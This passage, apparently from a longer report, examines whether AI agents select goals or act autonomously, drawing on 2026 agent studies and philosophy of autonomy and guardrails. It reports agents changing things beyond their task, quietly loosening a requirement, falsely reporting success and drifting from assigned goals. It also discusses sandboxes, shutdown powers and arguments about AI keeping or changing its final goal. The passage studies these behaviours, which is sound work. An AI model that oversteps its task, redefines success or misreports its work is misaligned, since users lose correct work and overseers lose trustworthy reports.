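When a request is vague, the agent's response affects who decides what the user left open. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a paper on agents that do research for users, sorts these responses into asking a question, stating an assumption and proceeding, or showing no sign of having noticed the vagueness. Asking returns the choice to the user. Stating an assumption leaves the choice with the agent but lets the user overrule it. If the agent shows no sign of noticing, the user may never learn that there was a choice.

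A different problem arises when an instruction doesn't make clear which object it refers to. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents maintenance jobs on software systems, with instructions that ranged from exact to vague. A vague one might refer only to "the old one" when several objects fit that description. In 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which agents acted, depending on the model and harness, they changed something they should have left alone or went further than the job required. An agent that deletes the wrong branch of a project is still carrying out the user's goal, but on the wrong object.

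### When a sub-goal takes over

An agent may also keep pursuing a sub-goal that no longer serves the main goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested several models, most of them from 2025, in a simulated investment fund. They instructed each agent to minimise emissions as a sub-goal for a first phase of 16 or 32 steps, then return to maximising profit once it had passed a set threshold.

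The newer models consistently recognised when the goal had changed, but some didn't fully follow the new one. Results were worse when a model took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. In the longer version of this test, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the profit goal within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into profitable shares but didn't sell the low-emission shares they already held.

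The details suggest that these agents acted out of inertia, although their trades alone could look like a choice of the environment over profit. The agents had identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but they left the old investments in place. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), which introduced the simulation, found evidence that models become more prone to repeating patterns as their context fills up. Most of this behaviour is better described as failed execution than as goal selection. It would be closer to goal selection if an agent had compared the two aims and chosen the one it preferred.

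### Redefining "done"

Coding agents sometimes consider the requested standard and then adopt another. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) studies cases in which an agent considers a design that meets a requirement but commits to one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable. In one task, a program converts the fields of a record, and some conversions fail. The agent was asked for a method that fixes the failed fields with new data "while preserving structured fields", meaning those already converted. It first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields. It then chose to merge everything, which could overwrite fields that were already correct, and described this as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The finished code failed two of 69 tests.

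Colas and colleagues define a goal as having two parts, its wording and a function that measures success. The agent kept the wording but changed the function. If a goal is defined as a set of acceptable outcomes, this was a small act of goal selection, because the agent changed which outcomes would count. It had no authority to do so, and the tests still applied the original standard.

Wang and Zhang find such choices in many tasks. Before any coding began, they asked agents where they had concluded that a requirement could be handled differently from what the task stated. GPT-5.6-Luna reported at least one case in 61 of 113 tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 105. The agents' reasons included a looser reading of the requirement, a belief that some situation would never arise, and a conflict with another requirement. The counts are rough because they include cases where the agent was still undecided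 and because two AI agents did most of the labelling.

In many wrong reports of success, the agent has not changed the standard for success. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything, but the page still requested 100 results at a time. The agent had the same standard in mind as the user but was wrong about whether its work met it.

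In other cases, people leave the agent to devise its own standard. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which compares combinations of models and harnesses, notes that none of the harnesses it tested revealed the acceptance criterion during the run, so every agent had to devise one. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) found in *Multi-step SWE* that failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations. These agents could choose how to check their work, but hidden tests determined whether it passed.

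### Agents that assign goals to other agents

Anthropic reports that its agents can now delegate hours of work to other agents. If a coding agent tells a sub-agent to write tests for a login page, it sets the sub-agent's goal. Ordering those tests is also one step in building the working website the user asked for. The same decision can therefore be described as choosing a goal or as carrying out a task, depending on whether one means the sub-agent's goal or the user's.

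In a long chain of agents, the user's goal can change without any agent deciding to replace it. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations. It means the range of instructions that someone carries out without examining them. If each agent has a broad zone, small misunderstandings pass from one to the next, and the last agent may faithfully pursue a goal that the user wouldn't recognise.

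An agent with standing instructions also has to decide whether to act at all. The theoretical paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) calls this the activation problem and gives the example of a personal assistant that notices a critical warning at work, a burst of family messages and a health alert within a short time. Its user has authorised it to watch for all of these, so raising any of them or staying silent is part of its job. But the signals don't come ranked by importance. When the assistant ranks them, it decides which of its user's goals comes first, which is closer to the senior engineer's work than to repairing a button.

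### How sharp the line is

Carrying out a task is easy to distinguish from choosing a goal when people fix both the objective and the measure of success before the work begins, and the agent can't change either. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude-powered agents worked for 800 cumulative hours on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers, though the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. People clearly set the agents' goal, because they chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

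The distinction would have been less clear if the agents had written the rubric, because they would have helped decide what counts as good supervision, even though people still chose the question. If the researchers had asked only for something useful in AI safety, the agents would have chosen the question too. The agents could also have proposed several rubrics for the researchers to choose from, or revised an approved one halfway through. Any exact point where discretion over the work becomes a choice of goal would be arbitrary.

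## Does a human-set goal rule out autonomy?

The agents described so far got their goals from people, either directly or through another agent. *Do AI agents have minds?*, a 2026 article in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public, argues that they are therefore not agents at all. The argument has four premises:

1. An agent must have goals of its own.
2. A goal is a system's own only if no human need stand behind it.
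3. People set the goals that ultimately drive AI agents.
4. The sub-goals that AI agents form have meaning only within those human-set goals.
5. Therefore, AI agents are not really agents.

The article draws an analogy with football. A pass to the wing has a point only because the team is trying to score. Likewise, the nightly build agent had a reason to store a copy of the outside components only because an engineer wanted a faster build. The article also claims that only living beings originate goals.

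The conclusion nearly follows from the premises, because final goals and sub-goals together cover every goal an agent could have. But the fact that people set a goal doesn't quite show that a human need is behind it, because the agent might have had the goal anyway, as a hungry child would want to eat without being told to by a parent. This gap hardly matters for today's coding agents, since no one thinks the agent would have wanted a faster build without the engineer. The premises are more doubtful than the step from them to the conclusion.

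### Whether an agent needs goals of its own

Many computer scientists would reject the first premise. Foster defines agency as "persistent, goal-directed computation" in which the system works out what to do as it goes, with limited resources and in surroundings that nobody has fully specified. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) judges systems by whether they can generate actions, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. A thermostat does badly by this standard because it only reacts to temperature readings and has no model of outcomes, not because a person chose the temperature.

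Ordinary English usage also supports the computer scientists' view. An estate agent sells a house because its owner wants to sell it, and people call her an agent because she acts for someone else.

A defender of the premise can answer that the estate agent had a mind and aims of her own before she met the client. The article in The Conversation is about minds, and a definition that helps engineers build software may not capture what makes a person an agent. On this reading, the premise is about a demanding kind of agency, close to what Luck and d'Inverno call an autonomous agent and well beyond what they call an agent.

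Dung (2025) takes a middle position in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposing that agency is a profile with several dimensions: how goal-directed and how autonomous a system is, and how well it can directly affect its surroundings, plan for the long term and act for reasons. A coding agent could score high on planning and low on autonomy. If Dung is right, a human-set goal may lower an agent's score on one dimension, but it would be too crude to conclude that the system is not an agent.

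A separate objection is that AI agents are not agents because they have no goals at all, only outputs that people find convenient to describe in terms of goals. This objection would apply even to a machine that nobody had instructed. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat it as partly a question about whether language models represent the world. They argue that the models satisfy key conditions in several philosophical theories of representation, and they examine dispositions to act separately. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, suggests asking whether there are good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives. A goal can help explain a system's behaviour whoever supplied it, so having a human-set goal would not by itself make a system fail List's test.

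### Where people's own goals come from

People did not choose their most basic goals either. Natural selection gave them hunger and fear, and their parents and teachers gave them many of their ambitions. If no goal with an outside source can be one's own, then nobody has goals of their own, which is implausible.

As worded, the second premise avoids half of this objection, because it excludes only goals with a human behind them, and evolution isn't human. Upbringing is harder to dismiss. A woman might become a doctor because her parents raised her to admire doctors, when she would otherwise never have thought of it. Her parents are behind her goal, but few would deny that it is hers. Likewise, breeders selected sheepdogs for the urge to herd because farmers wanted help with their sheep, yet the urge clearly belongs to the dog, which may try to herd ducks or children if it has no sheep.

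The best reply is that breeders and parents work on a creature that already has drives. Sheepdogs inherited theirs from wolves that hunted without human help, and the doctor had curiosity and a wish for approval before anyone mentioned medicine. A language model had no drives before people built it. A designer, unlike evolution, also intends a particular result.

A designer's intention may not make the difference, though. In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), the philosopher Alfred Mele imagines a goddess, Diana, who assembles a fertilised egg atom by atom so that the man who grows from it will perform a certain act thirty years later. The man, Ernie, grows up reflective and self-controlled. An identical egg could also have formed by chance and led to an identical life. If Ernie's goals aren't his own, it is hard to say why his double's would be, because the only difference is the intention of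 someone Ernie never met. Mele devised the case to challenge the view that free will is compatible with determinism, and some readers conclude that neither man is free. That conclusion wouldn't help someone who wants to deny autonomy to machines but not to people.

A more important difference is that a developer can keep retraining a model for as long as it likes after the goal is in place. Diana leaves Ernie alone, and parents eventually lose much of their influence over their children, who may reject what they learned. The developer's continuing control is a good reason to doubt that AI agents control their own goals, but it is a separate issue from where the goals came from.

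The claim about living beings has a longer history. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas distinguished having a purpose from serving one. A homing torpedo serves the purpose of the people who fired it. An organism must keep exchanging matter with its surroundings to exist, so some things are good or bad for it, whatever anyone else wants.

Luck and d'Inverno's car-factory robot, which recharges itself when its battery is low, looks like a counterexample. Jonas's defenders can answer that a robot with a flat battery is still a robot, while an organism whose metabolism stops for good is dead. But this doesn't settle what having a goal requires. If it only requires that a system's continued existence depend on its own activity, an artificial system that had to maintain itself might also qualify. If it requires consciously caring about something, bacteria probably don't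 qualify, even though they are alive. Jonas's claim is plausible for present systems, since a language model does nothing to keep itself in existence, but it hasn't been established for all the machines that could be built.

### Accepting a goal that someone else set

Suppose a manager tells an employee to reduce a factory's waste. The employee would never have chosen the job, but after a year she cares about it and would continue if the manager left. In Castelfranchi's terms, she adopted the goal, and it now seems to be hers as well as the company's.

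Defenders of the argument can point out that the employee adopted her goal for reasons she already had, such as her salary or pride in her work. A coding agent accepts an engineer's goal because its developer trained it to do what users ask. Even if that tendency counts as a motive, the developer put it there. The employee example therefore raises the same question as upbringing does, which is what ways of acquiring a motive leave it one's own.

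Harry Frankfurt held that a desire is a person's own, in the sense relevant to autonomy, if she now identifies with it, whatever caused her to do so. If an AI agent had desires and endorsed them, they would be its own in this sense, even though a company had produced both the desires and the endorsement through training.

Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains a counterexample to Frankfurt's account. Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher who formed her values through years of reflection. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares about other things too. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly give Beth the same values as Ann overnight. Beth now wants to work all day and, on reflection, approves of this desire. On Frankfurt's account, she is as autonomous as Ann. Mele denies that she is, because the brainwashers bypassed her own capacities for controlling her mental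 life and left her with values she can't practically get rid of.

John Christman's "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991) also requires the desire to have a suitable history. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her acceptance must not result from anything that inhibits her self-reflection. A desire to become a doctor that developed under her parents' influence can pass this test if they left her able to question it.

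| View | What makes a goal one's own | Employee who comes to care | Beth | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Conversation's premise | No human need stand behind it | No, if she needed the manager to set it | No | No |
| Frankfurt | Present endorsement | Yes | Yes | Not established |
| Christman | No resistance to how it developed, with reflection intact | Probably | Probably not | Not established |
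| Mele | A history that did not bypass her control over her values | Probably | No | Depends on what the training changed |

Mele's condition is the hardest to apply to AI. The first stage of training can't bypass a model's control over its values, because there is no earlier model with values to control. Later training looks more like Beth's case, since the developer replaces some of the tendencies a model already has. But the comparison holds only if those tendencies amounted to values and the model had some capacity to revise them. Christman's test is hard to apply because a developer can train a model to approve of its training, so its approval would be poor evidence that its reflection was intact.

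None of this applies to the engineer who wanted the nightly build to take 45 minutes. Typing a request does not change the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so it is more like instructing an employee than brainwashing her. In the argument from human-set goals, both the user's request and the developer's training count as "people setting the goal", but the history-sensitive accounts give a reason to worry about the training and little reason to worry about the request.

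### Goals that nobody set

The third premise has a lot of support. Western University's *We the Doomers* describes a progression from agents whose programmers expressed goals as rewards to agents given goals in ordinary language, and concludes that "it has always been the case that the goal is given externally". Science and Culture Today's *Is Anyone Home in the Machine?* (2026) quotes a more cautious version from Gaurav Suri and Jay McClelland's book *The Emergent Mind*. They write that AI systems "generally lack goal systems of their own" and that the goals organising their behaviour belong "largely" to the designers, who choose the training data and the rewards.

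People set the rewards, but training doesn't always produce a system that pursues what they had in mind. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known demonstration. The researchers trained a program to play a simple video game in which it earned a reward for collecting a coin, which was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the far end, skilfully avoiding obstacles on the way. Its designers had neither asked for nor wanted a program that runs to the end of the level.

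Language-model agents have unrequested tendencies too, such as the self-praise that the engineer with the three-role harness had to correct for.

Defenders of the premise can say that these are defects, and that a slow watch doesn't have the goal of making its owner late. This describes the self-praise well, since it may be only a habit. It fits the game less well, because the program got past different obstacles to reach the same place, and such flexibility is the usual reason for attributing a goal to anything. However, a goal that nobody set isn't automatically the system's own in the sense relevant to autonomy. A brain injury can leave someone with a craving that no person gave him, and he may hate it. So the third premise is false if it means that people choose everything an agent pursues, but this does little to show that agents govern themselves.

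The fourth premise is about sub-goals, and the football analogy supports it less than it seems to. No player invented football or decided that goals should count, yet a player who passes to the wing is certainly an agent. A defender of the argument will answer that she is an agent because she has a life outside the game. She chose to play, perhaps for money or because her friends play, and she can walk off. This is a fair answer, but it means that the meaning of the pass didn't determine whether she was an agent. All her actions in the match can depend on the aim of winning without making her any less an agent.

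Sub-goals can also outlast the goals they served. The psychologist Gordon Allport called this the "functional autonomy of motives" in 1937. One of his examples was a former sailor who longs for the sea, though he first went only to earn a living. The investment agents that kept their low-emission shares in Menon and colleagues' simulation look similar, but inertia explains their behaviour better than a new attachment to the environment. The premise is therefore probably true of most sub-goals that agents form now, but false as a general rule.

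### Agentic and agentive systems

Some computer scientists agree that today's AI agents lack true autonomy but give a different reason. In *Critique of Agent Model*, Xing, Deng and Hou (2026) distinguish "agentic" systems, whose competence comes from workflows that engineers built around them, from "agentive" systems, whose capabilities come from within the system itself. They compare the two on goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. An agentic system might depend on its harness to break a job into stages, remind it of its role and decide when it should stop and plan, while an agentive system would do all this for itself.

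Their proposed design, the Goal-Identity-Configurator (GIC), would break large goals into smaller ones, maintain an identity that changes with experience, and predict the results of possible actions with a separately trained model of the world. A learned component, the configurator, would decide when and how much to deliberate. The system would also keep learning while in use. In a passage quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes (2026), they call this learning "continuous and endogenous" and say the agent would update its parameters from real and simulated experience. In a comment posted with *Critique of Agent Model*, Deng wrote that better agents come from "models that can harness themselves".

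*Critique of Agent Model* is a position paper, and its abstract reports no test of the complete architecture. The same three researchers had helped test some of the ideas a month earlier. In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained language models with a configurator that decides at each turn whether to make a new plan, continue with an old one or act directly. A planning stage then predicts the results of the proposed actions. The larger of their two models averaged 71.3% across eleven benchmarks in mathematics, science, financial tables and web research. DeepSeek-V3.2, which has over twenty times as many parameters, scored 73.2% with the same tools.

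The evidence for the configurator is modest. On a sample of the benchmark questions, before the final stage of training, removing the model's option to skip planning lowered its accuracy only from 66.6% to 65.2%, though it also increased reasoning text by about a tenth. The language model also served as the world model, which was not trained separately. The experiment did not test whether a system could form its own goals, because each task was a question with a known answer and the reward depended mainly on getting it right. Deng and colleagues suggest that a similar mechanism could one day govern when an agent revises its identity or reconsiders how it has divided up its long-term goals, but leave this to future work.

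Their method also reveals a weakness in using "internal" as a test of autonomy. For the smaller model, they first built a workflow in which separate prompted modules handled planning and other parts of the reasoning. They then recorded what the workflow did and trained a single model to do the same. This moved the regulation of planning from external scaffolding into the model, as the agentive ideal requires, but people had designed it in both cases. An engineer could likewise train the goal of fast builds into a model instead of typing it into a prompt, and the goal would then be internal but still set by a human.

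Xing and colleagues therefore apply a different test from the article in The Conversation. Their test depends on how a system is organised, so a machine built by people could pass it. Even a fully agentive machine could fail The Conversation's test if its makers had chosen what it was for, because that test depends on who chose the goal. A system can be skilled at breaking a goal into parts without having chosen the goal itself.

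An agent's internal organisation still affects how much of its behaviour other people or programs decide. *Dalek* (2026) describes an intermediate stage in which an agent can write new code for itself, but a deployment script or a human operator determines whether that code survives a restart or becomes part of the agent. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that developers first train language models to predict text and later attach the tools and control software. It argues that keeping the model separate from this software makes governance easier but creates a bottleneck between them. A more agentive system might be somewhat harder to govern, although Xing and colleagues want theirs to remain under human oversight.

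### Whether an AI could change its final goal

It would matter less that people set an AI agent's goal if the agent could later reconsider it, just as it matters less who first took someone to church if she later examines her faith and keeps it. Many writers on advanced AI have thought that a rational machine could not reconsider its goal. Totschnig's *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) calls their reasoning the finality argument. According to this argument, a rational agent judges every action by its current final goal. Replacing that goal would make it less likely to be achieved, so the agent will never choose to replace it. For example, an AI whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible has no reason to adopt the goal of making fewer.

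Totschnig objects that an agent's goals depend on its understanding of the world. To pursue paper clips, it has to decide what a paper clip is, and it may conclude that a bent wire doesn't count in a universe with no paper left to clip. More precise wording wouldn't settle the goal's meaning permanently, because technical terms depend on scientific theories, which can change. Someone who received an old order today to collect phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed escaped from burning things, would have to work out what the order could mean now that nobody believes phlogiston exists. Totschnig counts this kind of reinterpretation as full autonomy for practical purposes.

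His stronger claim is that an AI with general intelligence would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if some value supports it, so it would ask whether its own goal was valid and might abandon it.

In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), the computer scientist Louise Dennis agrees that machines may change their goals but gives more practical reasons. She points out that the finality argument assumes a perfect reasoner. A real agent's predictions are imperfect, so it can accidentally change its goal through an action it expected to be harmless. It may also settle for a good enough action when it lacks the time to find the best one, or choose a low-risk action over one with a higher expected reward. An agent that reasons in these ways is not guaranteed to always protect its original goal.

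Dennis also questions whether full autonomy requires changing a final goal. Suppose an AI has the fixed goal of serving humanity. It makes paper clips until there are enough, then drops that aim and finds something more useful to do. Totschnig would presumably say that it lacks full autonomy because its highest goal never changes. Dennis is unconvinced, and adds that a machine might be fully autonomous even if people gave it its values. If so, the second premise of the argument from human-set goals is false even for final goals.

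Totschnig's case for revision is weak at one step, because an agent can know that a goal lacks justification without being moved to give it up. Many people know they have no good reason to collect bottle tops and keep collecting them. An AI could likewise understand every argument against making paper clips and still make them, unless it already cared about having justified goals. The Ethics Blog (2022) makes a related criticism, that Totschnig projects human self-images onto future AI. He shows that an AI could change its final goal, which is enough to answer the finality argument, but he gives much less reason to expect that it would.

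His 2020 description of current systems is now only half right. He attributed their fixed goals to their narrow knowledge and their inability to learn while operating. Language models now know about almost every subject, but the models in coding agents don't usually update their parameters during a job. These agents do sometimes reinterpret their goals. But the agent in Wang and Zhang's study that loosened the meaning of "preserving" hadn't learned anything that made the stricter meaning untenable. To count as autonomy, a reinterpretation should at least come from a better understanding of the goal, and this one looks more like a shortcut.

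### What follows for the three senses of autonomy

If autonomy means working unsupervised, the argument doesn't affect whether an agent has it. An engineer can set a goal and then leave the agent alone for a month, and how independently it operates doesn't depend on whether philosophers call it an agent.

The argument is stronger against the claim that agents select their goals. If people chose the final goal of a job, the agent didn't, even if it formed clever sub-goals for that job. But this conclusion applies to one job at a time. It does not cover an agent that gets an instruction as vague as "improve the product" and makes the important choices itself, and it gives no reason to think that a machine could never select a final goal.

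The argument that human-set goals rule out self-government fails as it stands, because a goal set by someone else can still be one's own, as it can for children and employees. Critics of AI autonomy could better object that there is no good evidence that agents endorse their goals, or that training gives them no chance to resist. These objections would still apply to a machine whose goals had arisen by accident, but not to one that had come to endorse a human-set goal in the right way. For now, they are reasons to leave the question open, and the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that an AI agent governs itself.

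### Whether people are responsible

The conclusion does not by itself show that people are responsible for whatever AI agents do. Even if there is no other agent to blame, nobody may be responsible, just as nobody usually is for storm damage. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines might create similar cases, because their makers and operators can't always predict or control what they will do. This could happen even with an agent that has no goals of its own.

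People can be responsible for what an AI agent does even if the agent is autonomous. A dog's owner may have to pay when it bites someone, even though the dog has its own reasons for biting. Employers often have to compensate people for harm that employees cause at work, but we don't regard those employees as tools.

Suppose the nightly build agent had deleted a payment test to save time, and the company had then charged customers twice. Whether the engineer was at fault would depend on whether she knew that agents sometimes delete tests, whether she could have protected the tests, and whether she looked at the changes before adding them to the main project. The same questions would apply to the agent's supplier, and none of the answers would depend on whether the agent's goal was its own.

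## Do guardrails rule out autonomy?

Even if an AI agent had its own goal, people could still restrict how it pursued that goal. They could cut it off from the internet, make it ask permission or switch it off. So someone who accepts that an agent with a human-set goal can be autonomous might still argue that agents aren't autonomous, since they work within limits set by people.

### What different guardrails do to a choice

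Permissions and isolation remove options. The sandbox would have stopped the nightly build agent from downloading a faster tool, whatever reason the agent gave. Approval steps allow an action only if a person agrees, as the engineer did when the agent proposed to edit two tests. Monitoring, interruption and shutdown let the agent act without asking, but somebody can still stop it. Training changes which actions the agent attempts. If a developer has trained a model to refuse to write malware, a filter that blocks malware may never have anything to block.

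Human professionals work under similar arrangements:

| What the guardrail does | For an AI agent | For a surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Removes options | Permissions, isolation | The hospital has no equipment for heart transplants |
| Requires consent | Approval steps | The patient must agree to the operation |
| Keeps a power to intervene | Monitoring, interruption, shutdown | The hospital can suspend her |
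| Shapes dispositions | Trained refusals, trained requests for clarification | Her teachers taught her to call a colleague when unsure |

People often replace one kind of guardrail with another. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code let more actions through without approval than new users do, but interrupt the agent more often.

Training an agent to ask for clarification limits it in an unusual way, because the agent applies the limit itself. Anthropic describes Claude as limiting its own autonomy when it stops to consult the user, then adds in a footnote that stopping to ask is "itself a form of agency". Both descriptions can be right, because the agent gives up some operating independence by asking but has to judge when to ask. A surgeon who knows when to call a colleague shows good judgement, and most people would trust her with more independence because of it.

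### The argument from guardrails

The case against autonomy can be put in three lines:

1. A truly autonomous agent is free of external limits.
2. AI agents work under limits that people set.
3. Therefore, AI agents are not truly autonomous.

AI agents work under limits. Anthropic detected at least one safeguard behind about 80% of the tool calls it sampled, and even an agent without approval steps runs on a model with tendencies from its training. But nearly everyone we ordinarily call autonomous also works under limits, so limits alone don't rule out autonomy.

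A surgeon decides where to cut and how to handle unexpected bleeding. She can't operate on a competent adult who refuses, and her hospital can withdraw her right to operate, but we still consider her professionally autonomous. In medical ethics, the rule that she needs consent exists to protect the patient's autonomy.

A licensed pilot may fly only certain kinds of aircraft and normally follows instructions from air traffic control. But American rules let the pilot in command depart from the flight rules as far as an emergency requires. Few guardrails on AI agents allow such exceptions. A sandbox, for example, confines an agent even when it has an unusually good reason to leave. The pilot therefore has more discretion than the agent, but both have some within their limits.

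Citizens live under laws against theft and can go to prison for breaking them. Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that obeying a law one has prescribed to oneself is freedom. Similarly, the Greek cities that claimed *autonomia* wanted to live under their own laws rather than without laws.

Defenders of the argument could reply that the citizen has a vote, the surgeon chose her profession, and either could leave for another country or job, whereas an AI agent had no part in making its limits and can't resign. Perhaps autonomy requires freedom only from limits that one had no part in making. This premise is more plausible, but most people are born under a constitution they did nothing to shape, and voting for the first time doesn't make them autonomous. The premise also makes the number of guardrails irrelevant, because a single imposed rule would disqualify an agent. The agent's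 autonomy would then depend on whether it could accept the rule as its own, which is also the point in dispute over human-set goals.

Another way to repair the argument is to say that limits rule out autonomy when they are tight enough. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz imagines a man who falls into a pit and spends the rest of his life there with enough food to survive. He can choose when to eat and whether to scratch his left ear, but nothing more important. Raz denies that the man has an autonomous life, because he has choices but not an adequate range of options.

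An AI agent that may run only one command is in much the same position. The nightly build agent had more freedom, because it could save time in several ways and its choice among them affected whether the job succeeded. Raz was writing about whole human lives, so his standard is too demanding for a single night's work, but it does show that the options a limit leaves open matter more than whether a limit exists.

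Some researchers treat guardrails as a matter of degree. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues score the code that runs an agent by the agent's possible impact and the oversight it receives. With an approach like this, adding an approval step lowers an agent's autonomy but does not necessarily eliminate it.

### A guardrail that never fires

Suppose the company's sandbox would have blocked any attempt to delete a test, but the nightly build agent never tried to delete one. Two ideas from philosophy, both developed for humans, lead to different answers about whether the block made the agent less autonomous that night.

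Harry Frankfurt's "Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility" (1969) argues against the principle that a person is responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise. In Frankfurt's example, Black wants Jones to do something, but will intervene to make him do it only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones, who knows nothing about this, decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never intervenes. Because Black played no part in causing the action, Frankfurt concludes that Jones is responsible for it even though he could not have done otherwise.

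The paper is about responsibility, but the same reasoning applies to autonomy if an action's autonomy depends on what actually produced it. The block on deleting tests did not cause the agent to spread out the slow tests. An identical agent without the block would have done the same work in the same order. On Frankfurt's approach, then, a guardrail that never fires during a run does not reduce the autonomy of that run.

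Critics of Frankfurt, including Robert Kane and David Widerker, ask how Black can know what Jones is about to decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, Jones's choice was already settled, and people who think free choices must be undetermined will not call it free. If the sign doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones could still have decided otherwise. Guardrails on tool calls avoid this difficulty because they check a command after the model has produced it, so they don't have to predict anything. The agent could therefore have attempted the deletion, but not succeeded.

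John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* has a closer parallel to a sandbox. A sleeping man is carried into a room where there is someone he longs to see, and he is locked in. He wakes up and gladly stays to talk. Locke says that he stays voluntarily, although he isn't free to leave.

Frankfurt's verdict also depends on Black having no influence on Jones's choice. Jones doesn't know about Black, but the model in Codex, for example, has a description of its sandbox in the prompt. An agent might leave the tests alone only because it has read that it can't delete them. The guardrail would then have influenced the choice without blocking anything. Frankfurt excused people who act as they do *only because* they could not have done otherwise. A developer could check for this influence by running the same job many times with and without the description and comparing what the agent attempts.

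Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) gives a reason to care about the guardrail even if it makes no difference to the run. Pettit distinguishes interference from domination, which is a standing power to interfere arbitrarily. His central example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. The slave still isn't free, because everything he does depends on the master's continued goodwill. A fair law, by contrast, interferes with people without dominating them, as long as they can control it and force it to take account of their interests.

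An AI agent's position is more like the slave's than the citizen's. A developer can pause, retrain or withdraw a model for almost any reason, and the model cannot appeal. A bill from two members of the US Congress would make part of this power compulsory. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which they introduced on July 23, 2026. It would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. On Pettit's account, an agent subject to such a power would lack independence even if no Secretary ever gave the order.

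However, Pettit's theory is about people, whose interests others ought to consider. If a coding agent has no interests, its developer can't disregard them, and so doesn't dominate the agent any more than a carpenter dominates a saw. Pettit's distinction shows that the agent depends on someone else's will, but it doesn't show that this dependence wrongs the agent.

Frankfurt and Pettit disagree about the unused guardrail because they address different questions. Frankfurt's case is about what explains a single action, so an unused stop button is irrelevant to whether the agent did last night's work by itself. Pettit's theory is about where someone stands in relation to others, so the button matters a great deal to whether the agent is its own master. It also matters who controls the button. A hospital that suspends a surgeon, for example, usually has to give grounds, and she can challenge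 them.

Neither idea helps much with approval steps or training. An approval step interrupts the agent every time, so it is never in place without intervening. Training makes the limit part of how the model responds, so no separate person is waiting to intervene.

### The case against building fully autonomous agents

Other researchers accept that an agent without limits would be fully autonomous, and conclude that nobody should build one. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) define fully autonomous agents as "systems capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints", and call systems that leave people some control "semi-autonomous". The argument from guardrails is therefore correct by definition.

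The key phrase in the definition is "beyond predefined constraints". Mitchell and colleagues illustrate full autonomy with a line of code that takes a user's request, writes a program and runs it. The nightly build agent did the same, as most coding agents do, but it worked inside a sandbox and under rules about tests. The illustration begins with a user's request, so a fully autonomous agent can get its goal from someone else. Full autonomy in this sense means having no effective limits, regardless of who chooses the goal.

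To assess the risks, Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, product marketing and news reports, and considered how giving agents more control affects fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They found that some benefits grow with autonomy, such as how much an agent can help, but concluded that more autonomy also increases the risks to privacy, safety and security. Their main worry about safety is that people have to write guardrails in advance and with a limited scope, while an agent that creates its own code can keep producing processes that the guardrails don't cover.

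Mitchell and colleagues also point to a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews had already rushed to their stations by the time people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. They would apply this lesson about human control even to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do most intellectual work. Its supporters hope that it could help with problems such as hunger and climate change, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that people should keep some control over it if anyone builds it.

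One reply is that an agent's risk depends heavily on what it can affect, not only on how independently it works. Anthropic had Claude rate the risk and autonomy of tool calls separately, each from 1 to 10. Automated health checks on computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. A rule that targeted only high autonomy would restrict the health checks and miss the chemical handling, which Claude rated as riskier.

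This answers part of the case. Mitchell and colleagues can say that the comparison is between different jobs, while they are concerned that any given job becomes riskier as people give up control of it. Most of the agents in Anthropic's sample also had safeguards, so the ratings are little evidence of what would happen without them. The reply shows that autonomy is a poor guide to which jobs are dangerous, but not that removing the last guardrail from a dangerous job would be safe.

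All four people who wrote the paper worked at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. AI agents broke into the company's systems seventeen months later.

### The Hugging Face incident

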